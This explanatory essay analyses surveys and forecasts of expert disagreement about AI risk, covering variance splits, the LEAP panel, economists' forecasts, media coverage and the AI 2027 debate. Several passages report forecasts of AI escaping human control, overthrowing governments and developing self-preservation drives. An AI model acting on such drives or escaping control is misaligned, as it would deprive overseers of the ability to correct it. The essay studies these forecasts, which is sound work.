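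The sizes of Bao's other groups are less certain. O'Donovan and colleagues give figures from a later version of the study, which Bao, Calice and Brossard published in 2025. The ambivalent group is still 40.9% of the scientists, but the share who expected mainly harms falls from 21% to 9.5%, and the share with middling views rises from 9% to 28.8%. Both versions use the same survey, so these differences don't reflect a change in the scientists' views.

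When many researchers are ambivalent, it is easy to exaggerate a dispute. A reporter can make the same researcher look like an enthusiast or an alarmist by quoting only their hopes or only their fears. But Bao's survey can't show how many ambivalent researchers take extinction seriously, because someone can expect AI to take many jobs and still think it will never threaten humanity.

### Which question is better?

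O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the resulting numbers hide how varied and uncertain their views are. A researcher who worries mainly about surveillance can't say so when asked about extinction. The UCL question didn't suggest an answer, so the 3% who named existential risk thought of it themselves.

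In the FAQ, Grace defends asking for guesses even if they are unreliable. People had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the surveys showed this was false. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully already depends on a guess about its harms and benefits.

Defenders of probability questions can add that asking people to name their top worry doesn't measure risk. The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and people can name a top worry without estimating either.

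Grace also criticises how O'Donovan's team ran their survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own, but the team reports 7.6%. Grace counts only the 4,260 responses they analysed, while they count all 7,595 people who started the survey. Her own 15% includes everyone who answered any question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. Her rate was still about twice theirs, and she paid respondents while they did not. She is also right that they left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. They say they kept only those whose respondents had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

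Probability questions hide some of the diversity in researchers' views. A median hides how much the answers vary, but the full set of answers to Grace's question shows much of it. Her question doesn't cover the range of subjects that researchers care about. O'Donovan's does, but it doesn't measure how seriously people take the worries they didn't name.

The probability question is better for measuring disagreement about catastrophe, because everyone has to give a view on the same event. O'Donovan's question is better for finding out whether the public debate concentrates on what researchers care about most, and the UCL results are strong evidence that it doesn't. Asking the same people both questions would show how many of those who give extinction a 10% chance call it their biggest concern.

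| Type of question | Example | What the answers can show about disagreement | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this harm? | Grace and colleagues | How far apart people's estimates are | Whether people with the same estimate give it the same priority |
| What worries you most? | O’Donovan and colleagues | How much people's top concerns differ | How likely people think any harm is, or what they think of harms they didn't name |
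| How concerned are you about each of these harms? | Pew Research Center | Which concerns people share and which divide them | Which concern comes first, or anything about harms not on the list |
| Are you more excited or more concerned? | Pew Research Center | How many people lean each way | Whether people in the middle expect a lot of both good and harm or little of either |
| How likely is each benefit and each harm? | Bao | Whether people who look neutral overall expect different things | How people weigh the benefits against the harms |
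| Which research goal should come first? | AAAI | Whether people want the field to do different things | Whether people who choose the same goal share a forecast |

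## Does the disagreement run between camps or within them?

If worried and unworried experts form two camps, knowing an expert's camp should let us predict their estimates fairly well. Statisticians check this by splitting the variance in the estimates into parts with different causes.

### How to split a variance

Two hypothetical experts forecast what percentage of taxi rides will be driverless in 2040. One expects 20% and the other 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, so each expert's own uncertainty has a variance of 10 squared, or 100. The two figures average 30%, and each lies 10 points from that average, so the disagreement between the experts also has a variance of 100. By the law of total variance, the pooled forecast has a variance of 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

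Researchers can also split the disagreement into a part between groups and a part within them. Suppose two engineers forecast 20% and 40%, and two lawyers forecast 22% and 42%. The groups' averages are 30% and 32%, and the gap between them accounts for only 1% of the variance among the four forecasts. If the same four forecasts were divided differently, with 20% and 22% from the engineers and 40% and 42% from the lawyers, the gap would account for 99% of the variance, and the dispute would be almost entirely between camps.

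### A panel of 339 experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has split the variance of AI forecasts this way using its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed about monthly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They invited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited AI researchers. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute pays them up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

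For questions about quantities, experts gave a central forecast and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's figures, pooled the curves and split the variance of the result. The table shows three of the forecasts.

| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts' central forecasts | Typical expert's own 50% range | Share of variance from disagreement |
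|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9–30% | 9–28% | 47% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% | 47% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10–50% | 10–43% | 52% |

The range of forecasts a typical expert considers plausible is almost as wide as the range across experts. Many experts would find both 9% and 30% quite possible, so two experts who give those forecasts don't necessarily hold opposing views. Across all questions of this kind, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. Among members of the public who answered the same questions, the share from their own uncertainty was only 37%, so they disagreed more relative to how unsure they were.

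Experts also disagree more when they forecast further ahead. Disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts of AI-assisted work hours for 2025 and 47% for 2030, while the total variance grew about fifteenfold. The standard deviation due to disagreement alone therefore rose from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

The split is approximate. Experts gave no figures outside their 50% range, so it depends partly on the curve shapes Murphy and colleagues chose. If experts are overconfident, their ranges are too narrow, and the split gives too little weight to uncertainty.

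### Economists and engineers expect similar futures

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the four professions they compared largely expect the same future, even though the experts within each one disagree widely. They compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. People often assume instead that economists doubt AI will progress quickly and that employees of AI companies expect it to.

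The groups are small, so the tests could have missed some real differences. But with groups of roughly this size, a test would usually detect a gap of about half a standard deviation. A gap that large between two equal groups accounts for only about 6% of the variance among their members, so even a difference that the tests narrowly missed would explain little of the disagreement.

Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts. The two groups did not differ significantly in 69% of the forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%. A few of the gaps were large. The median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with the median expert's 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of new-drug sales in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

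The gap between experts and superforecasters has since roughly halved on at least one broad question, which is how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale that runs up to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from mid-2025 and from April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

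These results are strong evidence against camps based on profession, but camps could still cut across professions. If a third of each profession belonged to a worried camp, the professions' averages would match even though the panel was deeply divided.

The 49% and 51% also come from questions about AI's progress and use, not about extinction. The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for extinction. For a yes-or-no event, a person's estimate also shows how unsure they are, with uncertainty greatest at 50% and smallest near 0% or 100%. An estimate of *p* has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*). In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. The total variance is 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136, and disagreement contributes 0.23 squared, or about 0.053. Disagreement therefore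 accounts for about 39% of the variance and the researchers' own uncertainty for about 61%. The 39% is probably too high, because it counts noise and different readings of the question as disagreement.

### Guesses about colleagues, reported as probabilities

Murphy and colleagues initially misstated the meaning of one widely quoted result from the panel. They described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Their paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

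But the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of a vote, not probabilities of the scenarios. One expert might be sure that progress will be borderline and split the panel evenly between "moderate" and "rapid". Another might think there is a 50% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 50% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 50% for "rapid", although they expect very different futures.

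Readers pointed this out in November 2025 in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results. The institute corrected the announcement and the paper, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show how the experts read the question, and some may have given a probability anyway.

The question was worded this way so that the institute can score the forecasts by counting votes, even if experts still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The error doesn't affect the 49% and 51%, which come only from questions where experts gave a range. But it shows how easily people can confuse a guess about what colleagues will think with a belief about the world.

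### Catastrophe in a slow world and a fast one

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe under slow progress and under rapid progress. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the experts' median answers.

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
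|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' estimates at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It gives these figures without mentioning the slow-progress or rapid-progress scenario, and both fall between the estimates for those two scenarios.

Medians don't show how far apart the experts are within each scenario, but they help show how much of the disagreement about risk could come from disagreement about speed. If every expert accepted the medians for 2100 and disagreed only about how fast AI will progress, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe would range from 2%, for someone certain of slow progress, to 10%, for someone certain of rapid progress. The highest estimate could be at most five times the lowest. In practice the gap would be smaller. An expert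 who gave rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress a 90% chance would estimate 2.8%, while one who thought the two equally likely would estimate 6%.

Actual estimates differ by much more than that. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. The two surveys asked about different events, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, disagreement about progress up to 2030 seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of that range. Most of it probably comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do, or about how fast AI will progress after 2030.

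The panellists' written explanations support this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than the AI experts were. A simple division into worried experts and unworried forecasters doesn't fit both results.

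### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) more directly separated disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. The study surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents first forecast economic growth and other measures for 2030 and 2050. They then repeated the forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was.

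The researchers needed all these answers because overall forecasts alone would not show whether economists disagreed about the speed of AI progress or about its effects. Two hypothetical economists might both expect growth of 2.5% a year without rapid AI progress. If both think rapid progress would raise growth to 3.5%, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, they disagree about speed, and their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 3.0%. If instead both give rapid progress a 30% chance, but one thinks it would mean growth of 3% and the other 8%, they disagree about effects, and their overall forecasts are 2.65% and 4.15%.

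Karger and colleagues found that disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. Beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variance in the experts' long-run forecasts than beliefs about how soon it would arrive. The median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62% to 55% by 2050.

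The economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts differed more when Karger and colleagues asked about rapid progress. The economists appeared to agree partly because they gave weight to slower progress. On average, they put the chance of slow progress at nearly 40%, and few expected it to change the economy much. If AI advances rapidly, disagreements that barely affect today's forecasts could become much more visible.

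Economists' published estimates also differ widely, even though grouping experts by profession would put them all in one camp. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital. Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, 7 to 19 times as much.

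Karger and colleagues contrast their result with Cunningham's (2025) argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow. Their method does not fully rule out that explanation, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could imagine the same AI in 2030 and still disagree about how much it will improve over the next 20 years. The method counts that as a disagreement about effects, although Cunningham could fairly call it a disagreement about capabilities.

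The instructions may have had a similar effect. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use. Two economists who disagree about how quickly companies will adopt AI therefore count as disagreeing about its effects. Disagreements about effects can also include disagreements about politics and managers' habits. But none of this makes the differences between professions any larger.

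### Two outlooks on AI

The best survey evidence for camps comes from Field, who asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found two outlooks, each made up of beliefs that tended to go together. People with the "AI as controllable tool" outlook think AI will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" outlook think advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

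Respondents' hopes for AI also differed between the two outlooks. Those who wanted AGI built soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. The table shows how average ratings differed by occupation.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
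| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

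The safety researchers differed from both other groups on the first four statements. All three groups roughly agreed on the last two, and industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

The safety researchers' averages appear to come from only seven people, because every figure in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example). Most of them came from Cambridge ERA:AI, a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Most of the other people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The table therefore mainly compares a handful of people from one safety programme with the wider field.

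Even so, most of the disagreement is within the groups. The statement that catastrophic risks are overstated divided the occupations most clearly, but a rough calculation from Field's figures suggests that occupation explains only about a fifth of the variance in the ratings. That share depends on who takes part, so an organiser can make a field look more divided into camps by inviting more people from the smaller side. If safety researchers had made up half of the sample instead of about 9%, and everyone had kept the same views, the gap between them and everyone else would have explained about two fifths of the variance.

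Field's "two distinct worldviews" are also patterns among beliefs, which don't necessarily correspond to two groups of people. Height and weight are correlated, but most people are somewhere in the middle, not in a tall, heavy camp or a short, light one. The same could be true of Field's respondents. Many of the links between beliefs may be weak, since Field counted any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. With a correlation of 0.25, one answer explains only about 6% of the variance in the other.

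Familiarity with safety research was also linked to respondents' outlook. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments rather than from rejecting them. But people who already fear AI have more reason to study safety research, so the fear may have come first.

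Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to be confident that the texts had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the result suggests that a brief explanation is unlikely to close the gap.

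### A summit of worried people

The widest gap between groups is between people who lead work on existential risk and AI researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for such leaders, surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 about a similar outcome within 100 years, the median answer was 5%.

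Measured in percentage points, the two groups' estimates overlap a lot. The leaders' mean was 34% and the researchers' was 14%, but the middle half of the leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%. Their standard deviation was 24 points, about the same as the researchers'. If the groups were the same size, group membership would explain only about 14% of the variance in estimates.

The groups look much more like camps when we compare their estimates as ratios. The 59 leaders disagree about whether the danger is moderate or overwhelming, but all of them put it at 5% or more. At least half of the researchers gave 5% or less, and about a quarter probably gave 0.1% or less.

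The leaders also expect AGI much sooner. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and none gave a date later than 2045. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Someone with exactly those views would put the overall chance at 50% only by the late 2050s. The definitions differ in ways that should have affected both sets of dates. The leaders' AGI had to do physical jobs as well as office work, which should have made their dates later. Other differences should have made the panel's dates later, because its AGI had to be on sale and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every office job, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed.

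Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to be more worried, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates explain about 6% of the variance in their risk estimates. Like the economists, the leaders seem to disagree mostly about what capable AI will do.

Recruitment could explain most of the gap in average risk estimates between the leaders and the researchers. In the 2023 survey, 41% of the researchers who answered the 100-year question estimated the risk at 10% or more. The average estimate among that 41% was between 27% and 35%, close to the leaders' 34%. A group can therefore be as worried as the leaders without special training or knowledge, because unworried people seldom join it.

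Wording may have widened the gap too. Some leaders thought humanity could lose power without the future being bad, and one put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The researchers' question counted disempowerment only if it was as permanent and severe as extinction, which rules out some of those milder outcomes.

Murphy and colleagues measured a similar recruitment effect in their panel. Experts with ties to effective altruism, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who took part. Reducing their weight to about 12% of the panel hardly changed the main results, so their over-representation didn't distort the panel's typical forecasts of AI progress. It could matter more for forecasts of catastrophe, where people with those ties are most likely to differ from everyone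 else.

Recruitment explains how two groups can have such different averages, but not which group is closer to the truth. Some people may have joined the safety field because they understood a danger that others had missed, and some because they were unusually easy to alarm, but the averages would look the same whichever reason was more common.

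## Do the best-known voices represent the experts?

Most people learn what experts think about AI risk from a few public figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Millions of people then discovered that leading researchers routinely put the chance of human extinction at 10%, 20% or "sometimes far higher", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The median estimate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was lower, at 5%.

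### Famous estimates and typical ones

Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls himself "relatively an optimist" but sees a 25% chance that "things go really really badly", according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Yann LeCun, by contrast, has called worries about existential risk "complete B.S."

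Some ordinary researchers share each of the three views. In the AI Impacts survey, the most worried quarter gave estimates of about 20% or more. Hinton would be fairly typical of that group, and Amodei would be near its low end, if "really really badly" means something like extinction. LeCun belongs with the quarter who gave 1% or less. The other half of the researchers gave estimates somewhere in between, which none of the three represents.

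One person can also give two different figures. Musk said 10% or 20% and thought he was agreeing with Hinton, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe the figure above 50% as Hinton's "independent personal assessment". If "independent" means that Hinton set aside other experts' views, both figures could be sincere, and a reporter's choice between them determines how extreme Hinton looks.

Company leaders differ more clearly from surveyed experts on timing. Murphy and colleagues point out that in 2025 these leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Amodei has repeatedly warned that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). In 2025, members of the LEAP panel expected, on average, that only 23% of them would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid, the scenario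 closest to the leaders' claims. In spring 2026, experts' median forecasts were an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 20%.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of statement. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2027 can truthfully say it could come that early, even if their median estimate is 2050. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because some leaders have given dates they expect rather than dates they can't rule out.

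The panel has moved slightly towards the leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one point on a 10-point scale, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and the rest changed it by a point or less.

Public statements may not match private beliefs either. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of all-powerful AI benefits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. If so, leaders would have a reason to exaggerate their fears rather than hide them. Coxon's account is one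 person's testimony and the editorial is an argument about incentives, so neither shows how far leaders' public and private estimates differ.

### Who gets heard

The best evidence on which researchers the news media choose predates ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the 150 received none.

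Ties to industry predicted which specialists would appear in the news, but citations by other academics did not. The 16% of specialists with industry ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the citations. Journalists told the researchers that they return to the same people because deadlines are short and a new source may not provide a usable quote. Some also take quotes from other people's articles. One said that once you find somebody who "speaks well", you stick to them, perhaps for too long.

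Industry also dominated a smaller, more recent sample. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Academics and campaigners appeared less often, and were usually presented as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they were claiming. This framing could make a dispute look wider than it is, because it presents experts with mixed views as opponents.

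These findings don't fit the theory that the media simply prefer people who predict disaster. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage as generally positive and led by industry. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, however, coverage rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more central to it, and writers linked AI more closely with danger.

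Groups can also pay for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

None of these studies recorded how likely the people in the news thought a catastrophe was, and no published study appears to have compared the estimates of experts whom journalists quote with those of experts they ignore. Industry's large share of the quotes doesn't show a bias in either direction. Amodei and LeCun have both spoken from inside large companies, and the AI Impacts survey found the same median in industry as in academia. The Forecasting Research Institute could test for a bias by counting its panellists' news mentions and checking whether the most quoted gave more extreme forecasts.

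Lists of signatures have a similar weakness. More than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, including Amodei and, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Even if all 300 had been among the 18,459 researchers AI Impacts reached, they would have made up less than 2% of that group. The other 98% didn't necessarily disagree, since nobody knows how many refused to sign, never saw the statement or don't sign things.

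### Opponents who wrote an article together

Two works published in April 2025 came to stand for opposite views of AI's future. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which set out eleven points of agreement. Several of these points depend on "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

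| What both sides agreed on | What still divided them |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology | Whether strong AGI is likely within a decade |
| Strong AGI built and deployed in the next decade would not be normal | Whether a laboratory can build it without long experience in the real world |
| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real work |
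| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether such failures will last about five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
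| Today's AI systems should not control critical systems | Whether people might safely hand over such control one day |
| Developers should accept audits and be open about safety | Nothing stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | Nothing stated |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | How fast it will spread |
| A secret, rapid jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous | Whether a rapid jump is likely at all |

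The article grew out of a July 2025 workshop where three of the participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were "quite surprised" to find none. They had publicly argued against one another and knew each other's work, so the result is good evidence that even well-informed opponents can overestimate how much they disagree about the next few years.

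Some of these points were easy to agree on, though. Almost anyone would accept that a machine able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology. The writers also agreed only that it was "possible" for AI to beat every major benchmark by 2027 or 2028, which someone could accept whether they put the chance at 20% or 90%. The "AI 2027" side agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Its three members' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

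The article doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe, and its writers say they disagree "wildly" about the long term. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" side disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, that control without alignment is enough, and that society can set "speculative" risks aside. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

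### A statement and a debate in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a varied group of public figures released a statement criticizing the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*).

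Yampolskiy and Soares signed it. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

People could sign the statement for incompatible reasons. It is about what Anthropic says and does, so someone who thinks self-improving AI is harmless could still sign it to condemn hypocrisy or a grab for power. The phrase "self-serving regulation" also covers different complaints. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, whereas an accelerationist might object that the company wants rules that would burden its competitors. People with very different forecasts can reach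 the same verdict on a company without their forecasts moving any closer together.

Nine days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that he had expected a debate but that they "ended up agreeing on a lot more than I expected". He had introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but that he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then. Even a well-informed host had overstated his guest's position and left out its condition.

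Their main disagreement was over whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computer chips, and each improvement speeds up the next, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such an explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. According to Patel, both thought this was not a huge difference. Moving from Erdil's estimate to Kokotajlo's would require evidence at least four times as likely to appear if this is going to happen as if it isn't. They also disagreed about how well powerful AI would treat people, and whether the good behaviour of current systems is any guide to that.

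Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he had earlier argued for 30 to 35 years or more, so he has moved a long way towards people like Kokotajlo, though they have moved too. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts by the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, is also alarmed. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

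| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every office job | 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Three "AI 2027" authors | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
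| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

Erdil was the sceptic in the conversation, yet he expects full automation sooner than the median panellist expected AGI. The panel answered six months earlier and its views have probably changed since, but its milestone was also easier to reach because it excluded physical work. Listeners who took Erdil and Kokotajlo as the two ends of expert opinion would have missed most of the experts who expect slower progress.

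The new forecasts give a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the joint article's claim that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their forecasts as much, the two sides now disagree about the near future. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about it. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed.

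### Does deep division mark an immature field?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the division among leading scientists is real and should worry people. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger, and ignorance of neural networks can't explain their disagreement.

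Experts in a mature field, the argument continues, don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Immaturity in a field is usually reassuring, because people can't build what they don't understand. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near an atomic bomb. But companies produce AI systems by training them, and can make them more capable without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still disputing the basic principles. They therefore don't find the lack of consensus reassuring, though they accept that it doesn't prove their thesis.

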